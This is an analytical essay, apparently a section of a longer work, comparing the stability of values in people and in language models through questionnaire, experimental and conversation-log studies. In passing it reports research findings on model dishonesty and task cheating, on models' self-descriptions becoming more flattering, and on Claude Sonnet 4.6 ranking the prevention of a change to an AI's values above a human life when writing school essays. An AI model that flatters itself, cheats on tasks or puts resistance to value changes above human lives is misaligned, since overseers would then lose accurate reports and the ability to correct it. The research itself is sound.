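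### ChatGPT in C++

Kovač and colleagues gave the portrait questionnaire to the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, changing only the text around the questions. In one experiment, the model first had a short conversation about chess, history, grammar, a poem or a joke. In another, the prompt included the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a type of music. In a third, they formatted the questions as an ordinary chat, a configuration file, or code in a programming or typesetting language. They asked each question separately, so the prompt never included the model's earlier answers.

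The conversations and the formats each shifted the scores on all ten values, and the music paragraphs shifted nine. The largest effect was on power, where the chat and C++ versions differed by d = 5.86. In the human studies that Kovač and colleagues collected, the largest effect was 0.53, found both for the change in conformity among young adults followed from about age 20 to 28 and for a text written to make readers more benevolent. Kovač and colleagues concluded that treating a model as an individual is a mistake, and proposed viewing it as a "superposition of perspectives" from which each prompt selects one.

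The result is good evidence that one questionnaire score does little to predict what that version of ChatGPT would have answered in another context. The comparison with people is much weaker, because the two values of d have different quantities in the denominator.

A human study has many participants, and s measures how much they differ. Kovač and colleagues had one model, so they asked it each question 50 times with the answer options in different random orders and treated the 50 orders as participants. The model always gave its most probable answer, so with the context fixed, only the order of the options could make its scores vary. They admit that the analogy is imperfect but defend it because participants and answer orders both make an average more robust. This is true, but it gives no reason to expect the two standard deviations to be similar in size. People's scores differ because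 some people care about power and others don't, while the model's scores differ because it has some tendency to prefer, say, whichever option comes first.

Suppose, for example, that the average score for power rises by half a point in both a group of people and a model. If the people's scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, then d = 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5. If the model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 because it mostly ignores the order of the options, then d = 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The model looks ten times as changeable, although the shift is the same. If the model became even less sensitive to the order of the options, which is surely an improvement, its d would be even larger for the same shift.

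The actual shift in C++ could have been large. Answers run from 1 to 6, so no average can move by more than 5 points, and a d of 5.86 requires a standard deviation below 0.86. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the score for power would have moved by about 1.2 points, which is a lot on a six-point scale. The fair comparison is in points on the scale, and the gap between ChatGPT and the young adults might then be large or quite modest.

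The substitution undermines rank-order stability even more. In people, a high figure means that those who cared most about benevolence still do. When the "participants" are answer orders, a high figure means that the orders that raised the benevolence score in one context also raised it in another, which would be evidence of a consistent bias. ChatGPT's figures, between 0.36 and 0.54, were lower than the human ones, but it isn't clear that a model with steady values should have scored higher.

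Ipsative stability survives best, because it compares a model's ranking of ten values in one context with its ranking in another and does not depend on how much participants differ. Here the results are mixed:

- Between pairs of music paragraphs, it ranged from 0.77 to 0.92.
- Between pairs of conversation topics, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.90.
- Between pairs of formats, it ranged from 0.05 (chat and C++) to 0.86 (chat and a configuration file).

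The human panels in the same comparison had averages from 0.59, for young adults over eight years, to 0.83, for children over three months. The two measures can give quite different results for the same change. ChatGPT scored higher on tradition after reading about gospel than after reading about heavy metal (d = 2.89), but its overall value rankings in the two conditions still correlated at 0.77. It's also debatable whether a paragraph about gospel is unrelated to tradition.

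The C++ result may reflect confusion about the questions rather than a change of priorities. Compared with chat, the C++ format lowered the scores for benevolence, universalism and self-direction and raised those for power and achievement. A model that cared more about dominating people would produce this pattern, but so would one that could no longer make much sense of the questions and gave similar answers to all of them, because its high scores would fall and its low scores would rise. The median ipsative correlation between chat and C++ was 0.00, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

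Kovač and colleagues also compared six models across the text formats, and which model was steadiest depended on the measure. The small model Zephyr was steadier than the March 2023 ChatGPT by average d (0.43 against 1.4) but less steady by ipsative stability (0.13 against 0.40).

### Characters across conversations

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, removed part of this problem by giving the models identities. They tested 21 models from six families. In one set of experiments, each model played 60 characters from Tolkien's books and 50 real people, held a short conversation in character on one of five topics, and then answered the portrait questionnaire. Rank-order stability is meaningful here because one character can be more benevolent than another and should stay so after a conversation about grammar.

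Even the best model, a version of Mixtral trained to follow instructions, reached only 0.43 with the fictional characters and 0.50 with the real people, compared with 0.57 for children followed from 10 to 12 and 0.66 for the young adults. When Kovač and colleagues lengthened the conversations from 3 messages to 43, Mixtral's figure for the fictional characters fell from 0.42 to 0.15. Its ipsative stability stayed high, however, so the characters were drifting towards the same set of priorities rather than becoming erratic.

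With no character to play, the same Mixtral model had an ipsative stability of 0.84 across topics, and the largest Qwen model had 0.73. Other models scored far lower. Meta's largest Llama 2 model had 0.17, and its chat-trained version had 0.47. Whenever Kovač and colleagues could compare a model before and after training for instructions or chat, the trained version had the higher ipsative stability. This fits poorly with a simple view of fine-tuning as a threat to a model's values, since here it was associated with steadier values.

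Kovač and colleagues say that their comparison favours the models, because a change of conversation topic is a much smaller disturbance than years of growing up. They therefore count a result below the human level as evidence of instability, but don't count a result above it as evidence of human-like stability. This is sensible, but the test with characters also puts the models at a disadvantage. The people in the panels answered as themselves, while the models had to answer as 60 different characters and keep them all apart. The low rank-order figures show that these models played characters unreliably. The figures without a character are closer to what we would want to know about an assistant.

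All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and Kovač and colleagues found big differences even among models of the same size, so their numbers are a poor guide to assistants released in 2026.

### Years against contexts

The human panels compare different times, and the model experiments compare different contexts. Setting the two side by side leaves half the comparison empty.

| | Same questions, different times | Same questions, different contexts |
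|---|---|---|
| People | Ipsative stability of 0.61 over 12 years | The panels do not measure this separately |
| A model with fixed weights | 1 by design, apart from any random choice of words | Ipsative stability from 0.05 to 0.92 for ChatGPT in 2023 |

If Kovač and colleagues had stored the March 2023 version of ChatGPT and repeated an identical test ten years later, choosing the most probable answer each time, the scores would have been identical because the weights would have been the same. By the standard psychologists apply to people, the model's values would have been perfectly stable. That stability would be unimpressive, but it shows that ChatGPT does worse than people only because the researchers tested it differently.

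We have some evidence of how people's answers vary across contexts, because a respondent may have been playing chess before one round of a questionnaire and telling jokes before the next. The correlation of 0.75 over six weeks therefore includes some ordinary effects of context, and they can't be enormous. That makes the results for conversation topics more informative than the result for C++. A person who had just heard a joke would probably not rearrange their priorities as much as ChatGPT did, with an ipsative correlation of 0.40 between the joke and grammar conversations. But we have no figure for how most people would answer a questionnaire in a programming language, and many would presumably fill it in at random.

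Both model studies changed only the context and did not retrain the models. We therefore can't use their results to judge whether a few hours of retraining changes a model's values more than years of life change a person's, although people easily misread them as showing that it does.

### When the score moves and the value doesn't

Even a perfectly matched comparison would face the problem that a score can change for several reasons. Robert Golembiewski, who studied attempts to reform organisations, and two colleagues distinguished three of them in 1976:

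- Alpha change is real change. Anna cares more about success than she used to, and her answer moves from 4 to 5.
- Beta change is a recalibrated scale. Anna joins a firm full of fanatically ambitious people and cares as much about success as before, but next to them she no longer seems very ambitious, so her answer drops to 3.
- Gamma change is a redefined concept. Anna used to think of success as a high salary and now thinks of it as bringing up her children well. Her answer may not move at all, although what she is rating has changed completely.

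Only alpha change is straightforwardly what we mean when we say someone now cares more or less about something. Gamma change may well be a change of values, but the difference between the two scores doesn't measure it, because the scores are about different things.

Researchers can test for some of this by looking at how the items for one value behave together. The usual model of the answer to item j is

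xⱼ = τⱼ + λⱼv + εⱼ

where v is how much the person really cares about the value, τⱼ is how high people tend to answer that item at a given level of v, λⱼ is how strongly the item responds to v, and εⱼ is noise. If τⱼ and λⱼ are the same in every round, researchers can treat a change in the average score as a change in v. A shift in τⱼ suggests beta change. If an item stops going along with the others, so that λⱼ changes a great deal, people may have started to understand it differently.

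Smallenbroek and Stanciu ran this test on the four of their seven values that had at least three items, and found that the same τⱼ and λⱼ fitted every round. That makes recalibration and redefinition less likely explanations for those four but doesn't rule them out, because if people recalibrated all the items for a value together, the result would look exactly like a change in v. Subtracting each person's average removes a recalibration that raises all their answers equally, but not one that affects only the items about ambition.

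In models, beta or gamma change could explain nearly every result above. A new format might change how readily ChatGPT picks the last option, which would be recalibration (beta change). Or ChatGPT might treat a portrait placed inside a program as text to continue plausibly, rather than as a question about itself, which is more like gamma change. The same test could help here. If the items about power still rise and fall together in C++, the case for a real shift is stronger, and if they don't, the questionnaire probably no longer works in that format.

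### Whether the answers describe whoever gives them

A questionnaire also assumes that respondents know something about themselves and will report it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this assumption on language models, including three leading ones run with and without extra reasoning. They used nine evaluations, covering dishonesty, demographic bias, cheating on tasks and other behaviour. In each, they measured how often a model did something in different situations, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and asked the model to predict those rates.

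In Blandfort and Pawar's study, a model's predictions of its own behaviour correlated with that behaviour at only 0.04 when it was given just a description of the situation, and at 0.24 when it could read the exact test questions. With the same questions in view, the model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its own behaviour slightly better, at 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves predicted it better still, at 0.35. The leading models were no better than the small ones at identifying which tendencies were their own. Asking a model about itself reliably made the answers more flattering.

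Blandfort and Pawar did not use Schwartz's questionnaire, and a model might report its broad priorities accurately even if it cannot predict how often it will give in to an argument about chemistry. Still, their result makes it risky to assume that a model's answers to a values questionnaire describe that model. If the answers mostly describe AI assistants in general, a prompt that shifts the scores may change which character the model describes without changing how the model behaves.

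People's self-descriptions are also far from perfect guides to their behavior. In *Values and Behavior* (2003), Anat Bardi and Schwartz compared people's stated values with how often they acted on them. The link was strong for stimulation and tradition, moderate for values such as power and universalism, and weak for benevolence, achievement, security and conformity. Many people who say they care about helping their friends, for example, are not much more helpful than anyone else.

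The correlations for people and models measure different things, so they don't show that the two are equally bad at this. Blandfort and Pawar compared situations within one model, so general knowledge of how assistants behave could raise the correlation, and they needed the question about AI agents in general to detect that effect. Bardi and Schwartz compared different people. A general theory of human nature would lead everyone to give the same answers, so it couldn't explain why people who say they value tradition follow it more than people who say they don't, and any such link must come from something that differs between people.

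The study of characters comes closer to the human design. Kovač and colleagues had each character decide how many of ten coins to give a beggar, and checked whether the characters who scored high on benevolence gave more. They did in the most stable models, but even the best model's correlation was below 0.3. That is weak, though benevolence is also one of the values that correlate only weakly with behavior in people.

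A model's self-reports can also be out of date. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour to teach them to predict it better. The training improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the retrained models were partly describing their earlier behaviour.

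## Experiments that change the situation or the incentive

Self-descriptions are an uncertain guide to behaviour, so other researchers change the surroundings of people or models and watch what they do. People respond far more than their fairly steady questionnaire scores would suggest. Models respond too, but the experiments on them differ from those on people in ways that make people and models hard to compare.

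### Seminary students in a hurry

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) recruited students at Princeton Theological Seminary for what they described as a study of religious education and vocations. The students first filled in questionnaires about their religion, including whether they treated it as a means to other ends, an end in itself or a search for meaning. In a second session, an assistant asked each student to give a short talk in the building next door. Some were to talk about careers for seminary graduates, and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a robbery victim whom a priest has walked past. The assistant told some students they were late, told others to go right over, and told the rest they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed an accomplice slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

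Of the 40 students, 16 offered some kind of help. Among those with time to spare, 5 of 8 helped (63 per cent), compared with 10 of 22 in the middle group (45 per cent) and 1 of 10 who were late (10 per cent). None of the measures of religiosity predicted who would help. Darley and Batson assigned the students to these groups at random, so we have no reason to think the late students cared less about strangers than the others.

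Interviews afterwards suggest that hurry kept students from helping in two ways. Some had seen the man but only later worked out that he might need help. Others arrived looking anxious, and seem to have decided not to stop because the experimenter was depending on them. Darley and Batson attribute their failure to stop to "conflict, rather than callousness". In a 1978 follow-up experiment, Batson and colleagues found that hurry reduced helping mainly when participants believed the research badly needed them, which fits this explanation.

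The numbers are small, though, and one more helper among the late students would have doubled their rate. People most like to retell the finding that the topic of the talk had no statistically significant effect, but 53 per cent of the students who spoke on the parable helped, compared with 29 per cent of the others. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald objected in 1975 that such data could not show that the parable made no difference.

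### Milgram's variations

In the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram of Yale University told volunteers that they were helping with research on memory. Each volunteer acted as a teacher and pressed a switch to shock a learner for every wrong answer, working up from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. Whenever the volunteer hesitated, an experimenter told him to go on. Milgram then changed one feature at a time and reported the results in *Obedience to Authority* (1974).

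| Variation | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner out of sight in the next room | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Volunteer has to force the learner's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | About 20% |
| Two other teachers, both accomplices, refuse to go on | 10% |
| Somebody else presses the switch while the volunteer helps | 93% |

Milgram recruited different people for each variation, but in much the same way, so one group of 40 is unlikely to have valued strangers' welfare so much less than another. Many of those who obeyed also sweated, trembled and argued with the experimenter, so they evidently still cared about the learner.

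The basic result has held up fairly well. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Jerry Burger stopped the procedure at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and 70 per cent of his volunteers were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent at the same point in Milgram's version. The meaning of the obedience is less certain. Only a little over half of Milgram's volunteers later said they had fully believed that the shocks were painful. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) reanalysed records from his archive and found that in 18 of 23 variations, the full believers gave weaker shocks on average than the doubters. Somebody who suspects that the learner is acting can press the switch without going against any of their values.

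### Fines for late parents

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, changed an incentive. They counted late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels for each child whose parents came 10 or more minutes late. The fine was modest, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of week 17, the centres cancelled it without explanation.

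Averaging the figures for each centre gives the following numbers of late pick-ups per week.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 to 4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5 to 16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17 to 20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

The fine was meant to reduce lateness but roughly doubled it, and lateness stayed high after the centres cancelled the fine. This looks more like a change of values than anything the seminary students did, because it outlasted its cause. But Gneezy and Rustichini's first explanation involves no change of values. The contract didn't specify what would happen to parents who were often late, so parents may have feared something serious, such as the centre expelling their child. The fine led them to think that 10 shekels was the worst penalty they would face, and they still thought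 so after the fine ended.

In their second explanation, which concerns social norms, parents had seen the teacher who waited with their child as doing them a kindness that they shouldn't abuse. The fine turned the waiting into a service with a price, and parents felt free to buy as much as they liked. Even this explanation doesn't require new values, since a parent could still believe that it is wrong to exploit someone's generosity but no longer think that the teacher was being generous. Gneezy and Rustichini say that their data cannot rule out either explanation, and they did not measure what the parents cared about.

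Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a fine still a price?*, described a similar day-care centre to people in an online survey and asked how they would behave. Respondents said that a fine would make them late less often, and that they would return to their starting level of lateness once it ended. The survey also found very little evidence that fines weaken social motives. The respondents only imagined the fine, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it's a reason not to rely too heavily on six centres in one city.

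### Situationism and the reply from averages

Findings like these became evidence in a dispute about whether people have stable characters. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed attempts to predict people's behavior in one situation from a personality test or from their behavior in another situation. The correlations were rarely much above 0.3. Forty years earlier, as Darley and Batson mention, Hartshorne and May had found that people who were honest in one situation were not particularly likely to be honest in another.

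The philosophers Gilbert Harman, in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999), and John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), used such experiments to argue that most people do not have traits such as compassion in the ordinary sense. People with such a trait would act compassionately across the wide range of situations that call for it, but trivial changes in the situation, such as being a few minutes late, make a great difference to what people do. Harman suggested that there may be no character traits at all, while Doris allowed for narrow ones, such as courage when sailing with friends in bad weather. If this argument also applies to values, most people have few broad values to keep, which undermines the claim that people's values resist change.

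The main reply came from psychologists, above all Seymour Epstein in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979). A single act depends heavily on accidents, such as whether someone slept badly, and these tend to cancel out over many acts. Suppose that people's behaviour on any two occasions correlates at r. If we average each person's behaviour over k occasions, and again over another k, the expected correlation between the two averages is

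r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.2 and k = 20, this gives 4 / 4.8 = 0.83. A person's average helpfulness over 20 occasions is therefore a good guide to their average over the next 20, even though their helpfulness on Monday is a poor guide to their helpfulness on Tuesday. The formula assumes that the occasions are all of a similar kind, which is one reason to look at the variation researchers have recorded in everyday life.

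The power of situations is also easy to exaggerate. In Darley and Batson's data, the correlation between hurry and whether a student helped was −0.37, not much stronger than the 0.3 that seemed disappointing for traits. David Funder and Daniel Ozer made this comparison in 1983 for several famous experiments, including Milgram's, and got similar results.

Both sides seem to be partly right. We can't predict from an average whether a particular student will stop for a particular man, and Harman and Doris are right that people are overconfident about such predictions. But a value should show up across many situations, so the average is much better evidence of it than what a student does on one afternoon in an alley. Likewise, a single answer that changes with the prompt is weak evidence that a model has no stable priorities.

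### How researchers estimate a model's utilities

Researchers can collect thousands of choices from a model in an afternoon, so they can average over far more answers than a human volunteer could reasonably give. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two events at a time and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B". They repeated each question and put the options in both orders, because an indifferent model often picks the same letter whichever event it labels.

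They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. They assumed that an event's utility, meaning how much the model wants it, varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns its input into a probability between 0 and 1, using the normal curve. If μ(x) is 1, μ(y) is 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x in Φ(1), or about 84 per cent, of trials. A computer adjusts all the averages and variances until the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible.

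This could easily have failed, because no set of averages can reproduce circular preferences, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, the horse to a parrot and the parrot to the kayak. Mazeika and colleagues found that such circles became rarer as models grew more capable, and made up less than 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest ones. The utilities also partly predicted answers outside the A-or-B format. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

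To calculate an exchange rate, Mazeika and colleagues estimated utilities for different amounts of each good and fitted a curve, so that N units of good X have the utility

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

The exchange rate is the pair of amounts at which two goods have equal utility. Suppose a is 1 for lives saved in two countries, while b is 0 for the first and 2.3 for the second. Then ln N₁ = ln N₂ + 2.3, so N₁ is about 10 times N₂, and the model treats ten lives in the first country as worth one in the second. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued about ten American lives as much as one Japanese life. Small changes in the choices can change these rates a lot. In the example above, raising the second country's b by 0.7 would double the rate from 10 to 20.

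Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models. They found that the models' utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options or put long records of unrelated software work before the questions. None of these changes gave the models a different task.

### The same choices in five writing tasks

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task. They asked five models to choose between two options as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no task specified. Each model could reason for a few hundred words before choosing. The experiments produced more than 1.2 million choices.

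In the first experiment, five models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has better "vibes" and which is more democratic. Trhlik and colleagues compared each model's choices on each question across ten possible pairs of writing tasks, making 300 comparisons. The choices differed significantly in 37 per cent of these, against about 5 per cent expected by chance. They also tested how much one model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, changed for less interesting reasons. Paraphrasing the question made a significant difference in 10 per cent of comparisons and changing the randomness of the output did so in 5 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for changing the writing task.

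The second experiment used Mazeika and colleagues' approach with 50 outcomes, but fitted a separate set of utilities in each context. In these data, "context-conditioned" means that each outcome x has an average utility μ(x | c) that depends on the context c, rather than a single average μ(x). A claim about what the model prefers is therefore incomplete without c.

The broad ordering of the outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. This is a weak test, because the list runs from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and almost any agent that understood the questions would put these at opposite ends. Finer comparisons changed much more. Among outcomes about saving human lives in different regions, the correlation between the two least similar contexts averaged 0.71 across the models. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay,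 it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given region, for six of the seven world regions. When it was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or had no task, it did so for none.

To measure exchange rates, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided the size of one outcome's utility by that of another. For example, with no task specified, saving a life might have a utility of 3 and receiving a million dollars a utility of 1.5. If the utility of the money fell to 0.6 in a video script and that of saving a life stayed the same, the ratio would rise from 2 to 5, a 2.5-fold change. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest.

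This figure compares the largest and smallest of five estimates, which exaggerates the effect of any noise. The typical shift between two contexts was smaller, at 1.55-fold. A ratio also becomes very unstable when the outcome in the denominator is worth almost nothing, which may explain why some pairs of outcomes shifted more than 38-fold. But the median is much less affected by this, and a 1.55-fold change in the value placed on a life is still large.

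Trhlik and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the smallest Llama model was the least. This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that more capable models are more coherent. A model can avoid circular preferences within every context and still rank things differently in each one, just as a person can consistently choose X in private and Y in public.

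The results also do not show whether the model has different priorities in each context or one steady priority, such as writing what readers of a school essay expect. Trhlik and colleagues do not try to distinguish between these explanations.

### Ten rounds of debate

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to a before-and-after experiment in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked a model about moral dilemmas and about whether to comply with risky requests, had it debate the question with another model for ten rounds, and asked again. They also gave the models tasks in which each choice of software tool implied a position, and had another model judge which position the choice reflected.

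| Model | Stated beliefs that changed after debate | Behaviour that changed after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% |

When the other model used a specific persuasive technique, such as presenting information, GPT-5 changed up to 72.7 per cent of its stated beliefs. It changed 13.5 per cent of its answers to political questions after reading long political texts, and only 1.7 per cent after doing its own web research.

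These percentages probably overstate how much GPT-5's moral outlook changed. Geng and colleagues chose safety questions on which one model complied and another refused, and moral dilemmas on which models often disagree, so the answers were probably easier to change than most. GPT-5's agreement moved by an average of 29.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is a large shift but often not a complete reversal. Some answers might also have changed if the researchers had asked twice without a debate. The debate was still in the context when they asked again, so the changes would not have carried over to a new conversation.

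### What a matched experiment would hold constant

The people in the human experiments had something at stake. The volunteers who believed Milgram thought they were hurting someone, and the parents in Haifa paid with their own money. But neither Milgram nor Gneezy and Rustichini measured their participants' values before and after. Darley and Batson measured religiosity only beforehand, and they put each student in only one condition, so we can't tell how much any individual's behaviour would have changed.

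The model experiments have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Trhlik and colleagues tested every model in every context, and Geng and colleagues asked the same questions before and after. But the models' answers had no real consequences for anyone, including the models, and this could matter a great deal. In the day-care research, parents came late more often after a real fine was introduced, while people in another study who only imagined the fine said they would come late less often. Other differences between the two studies may explain the conflict, but it is still a reason for caution about predicting behaviour from hypothetical choices.

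The easiest way to match the human and model experiments would be to run Trhlik and colleagues' experiment on people. Volunteers would write the same five kinds of text and choose between the same options, with the same instructions and the same chance to think first. Comparing all 50 outcomes would require 6,125 choices from each person, even without repeats, but comparing ten would require only 225. Researchers could then calculate the same correlations and exchange rates for each person and each model. They would also need to repeat some questions within a single context to measure how much answers vary when nothing has changed.

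Real stakes are harder to match between people and models, because a model has no use for a bonus. A donation would suit both, so researchers could let each person or model divide money between two charities, say that they will carry out some of the choices, and then do so. The model might still suspect a test, as some of Milgram's volunteers did.

To study lasting effects, researchers would measure behaviour before, during and after an incentive, with a comparison group that never receives it. Persistence is the effect after the incentive ends divided by the effect during it, with any change in the comparison group subtracted from each. For the day-care centres, this is (10.7 + 1.8) / (8.4 + 0.8), or about 1.4, so the fine had a larger effect after it ended than while it was in force.

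For a model, "after" could mean in a new conversation or later in the same one. In a new conversation, researchers will find no persistence, apart from noise. The fairer comparison is to continue the conversation and tell the model that the incentive has ended, because the model then still has the earlier exchange in its context, just as the parents remembered the fine.

Both groups should also answer the same questions about their priorities at each stage. If the parents in Haifa had kept coming late but ranked consideration for the teachers as highly as before, the fine would be more likely to have changed only what they expected to happen to them.

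## Records of daily life and of models in use

Experiments show how people and models respond when a researcher intervenes. To learn how much people vary the rest of the time, psychologists use experience sampling, in which participants report several times a day what they are doing or pursuing in daily life. Companies that run language models have similar records in their conversation logs. The two are the closest match available between records of people and of models, because both cover many ordinary situations that no experimenter designed.

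### Varied hours and steady weeks

The psychologist William Fleeson ran three such studies on students for *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001). According to *Personality dynamics at work* (Beckmann, Birney and colleagues, 2021), the students reported five times a day for two to three weeks. Each time, they rated their current behaviour on five broad traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness.

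Fleeson explains in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) that the typical student regularly showed nearly every level of every trait. One person's behaviour varied more from occasion to occasion than people's averages varied from one another, and about as much as that person's emotions did. Yet when Fleeson averaged each person's reports for two different weeks, the two sets of averages typically correlated at around 0.9.

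Epstein's formula for averages shows how these results fit together. Let B be the standard deviation of people's long-run averages, and W the standard deviation of one person's reports around their own average. If the ups and downs are independent, the expected correlation between single reports is

r = B² / (B² + W²)

If W is twice B, single reports correlate at only 1/5 = 0.2. Five reports a day for a week make 35 reports, and Epstein's formula then gives a correlation of 0.90 between weekly averages. Fleeson's correlation therefore suggests that students varied within themselves roughly twice as much as they differed from one another.

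A correlation between two nearby weeks doesn't show that people stay the same for years. Shryock, Condon and Weston found that averages of about 14 emotion reports per person reached a correlation of 0.50 over one year, which they call modest. Some hour-to-hour variation is also a response to circumstances. Fleeson found that students' extraversion changed with the time of day and the number of people present, more for some students than for others.

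Part of the spread may come from how people use rating scales. In earlier research, people whose ratings of their own moods varied a lot also tended to give varied ratings of unrelated things, including characters from *The Simpsons*. *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality* argues that this pattern could have another explanation, but the pattern is still a reason not to treat every difference in spread as a difference in behaviour.

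### What matters to people during an activity

A talkative person need not care about being talkative, so extraversion is not a value. *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2018) applied experience sampling to values. It distinguishes value traits, what matters to a person in general, from value states, what matters to them during a particular activity. A value in the sense of a lasting priority is a value trait.

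The study collected value states from 374 people during 13,873 activities, or about 37 per person. A related paper, *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019), describes the method. A phone app prompted participants at seven random times a day for a week. Each time, they reported what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes, and then how important each of nine of Schwartz's values had been to them during the activity. They also marked each activity as their own choice or as imposed by another person or by circumstances.

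*Testing the Circular Structure and Importance Hierarchy of Value States* found Schwartz's circle of compatible and conflicting values in activities that people had chosen, but not in those imposed on them. An assistant's tasks are nearly all imposed, since a user decides what each conversation is about. If a model's expressed values don't form the circle, that is only weak evidence that it has no values, because people's values didn't form it in the most similar activities either.

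Skimina and colleagues do not expect a person with a strong value trait to express it all the time. Someone who values benevolence is especially sensitive to occasions for it, but may go a whole afternoon without meeting one. This is plausible, and it explains how a steady priority can produce varied behaviour. It also makes the priority hard to disprove, because a researcher can always say that the afternoon lacked the right trigger. The claim is easier to test if researchers specify the triggers beforehand.

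### Labelling values in real conversations

The largest early study of this kind on models was Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025). It started with a random sample of 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025. A language model removed those in which the answers were mainly factual, leaving 308,210 in which Claude had to use more judgement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had also produced most of the answers, then read each remaining conversation and wrote short labels for the values it found.

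Huang and colleagues define a value as any normative consideration that seems to influence Claude's answer, whether or not Claude mentions it. Suppose a user complains that their job doesn't match its description. The label might be "personal agency" if Claude suggests reshaping the role, or "professional growth" if it suggests using the job to learn new skills. Human reviewers judged that the labels accurately represented the conversation 98.8 per cent of the time.

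The process produced 3,307 different values for Claude. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4 per cent of conversations), professionalism (22.9), transparency (17.4), clarity (16.6) and thoroughness (14.3). Three-quarters of the values each appeared less than 0.04 per cent of the time.

Huang and colleagues measured how consistently each value appeared across tasks by dividing the standard deviation of its frequency by the mean. Transparency had the lowest ratio, at 1.23, followed by helpfulness at 1.30 and thoroughness at 1.42. They call these Claude's most "task-invariant" values, but a ratio above 1 means that the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so even these values varied a good deal. If the frequencies are raw counts, some of that variation reflects differences in how common the tasks were.

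Other values were tied to particular tasks. Healthy boundaries appeared unusually often in relationship advice, historical accuracy in discussions of controversial events, and human agency in discussions of the ethics of technology. Huang and colleagues compared how often a value and a task co-occurred with how often they would have if they were unrelated. The difference for historical accuracy was 24.55 in standardised units, where 4.33 was enough for statistical significance. In a sample this large, though, a high figure is clearer evidence that a link exists than that it is strong.

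Huang and colleagues themselves treat historical accuracy as a form of honesty. An honest accountant keeps accurate books at work and admits at home that she broke the vase, and a researcher with enough labels could record those as two context-dependent values. With broader labels, the same behaviour would look more constant. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that Claude has thousands of values and swaps them from task to task.

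Users' values also affected Claude's. When Claude supported a user's stated values, it expressed at least one of the same values 20.1 per cent of the time. In 3.0 per cent of conversations it strongly resisted the user, typically when the user wanted something harmful or unethical and expressed values such as rule-breaking. In those conversations it matched the user's values only 1.2 per cent of the time. They are better evidence of lasting priorities than the supportive conversations are, because a model that simply copied its users would not resist them.

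### Three Claude models in twenty languages

A follow-up in July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, made it easier to compare systems. Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations, split about equally across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and 20 languages. It reduced the 3,307 labels to a fixed list of 339, and Claude marked each one as present or absent in each conversation. A statistical procedure then found which values tended to occur together and placed every conversation on four scales. One scale runs from deference (accommodating what the user wants) to caution (guarding against harm), and another from warmth to rigour.

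Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so that a model would not seem warm merely because people brought it their personal problems. Sonnet 4.6 still leaned towards warmth and deference, and Opus 4.7 towards caution and detailed explanation. Claude was also warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian, so two people asking about the same business plan in different languages could get noticeably different impressions of it. Anthropic doesn't know how much of this variation comes from uneven training data and how much from the manners that go with each language.

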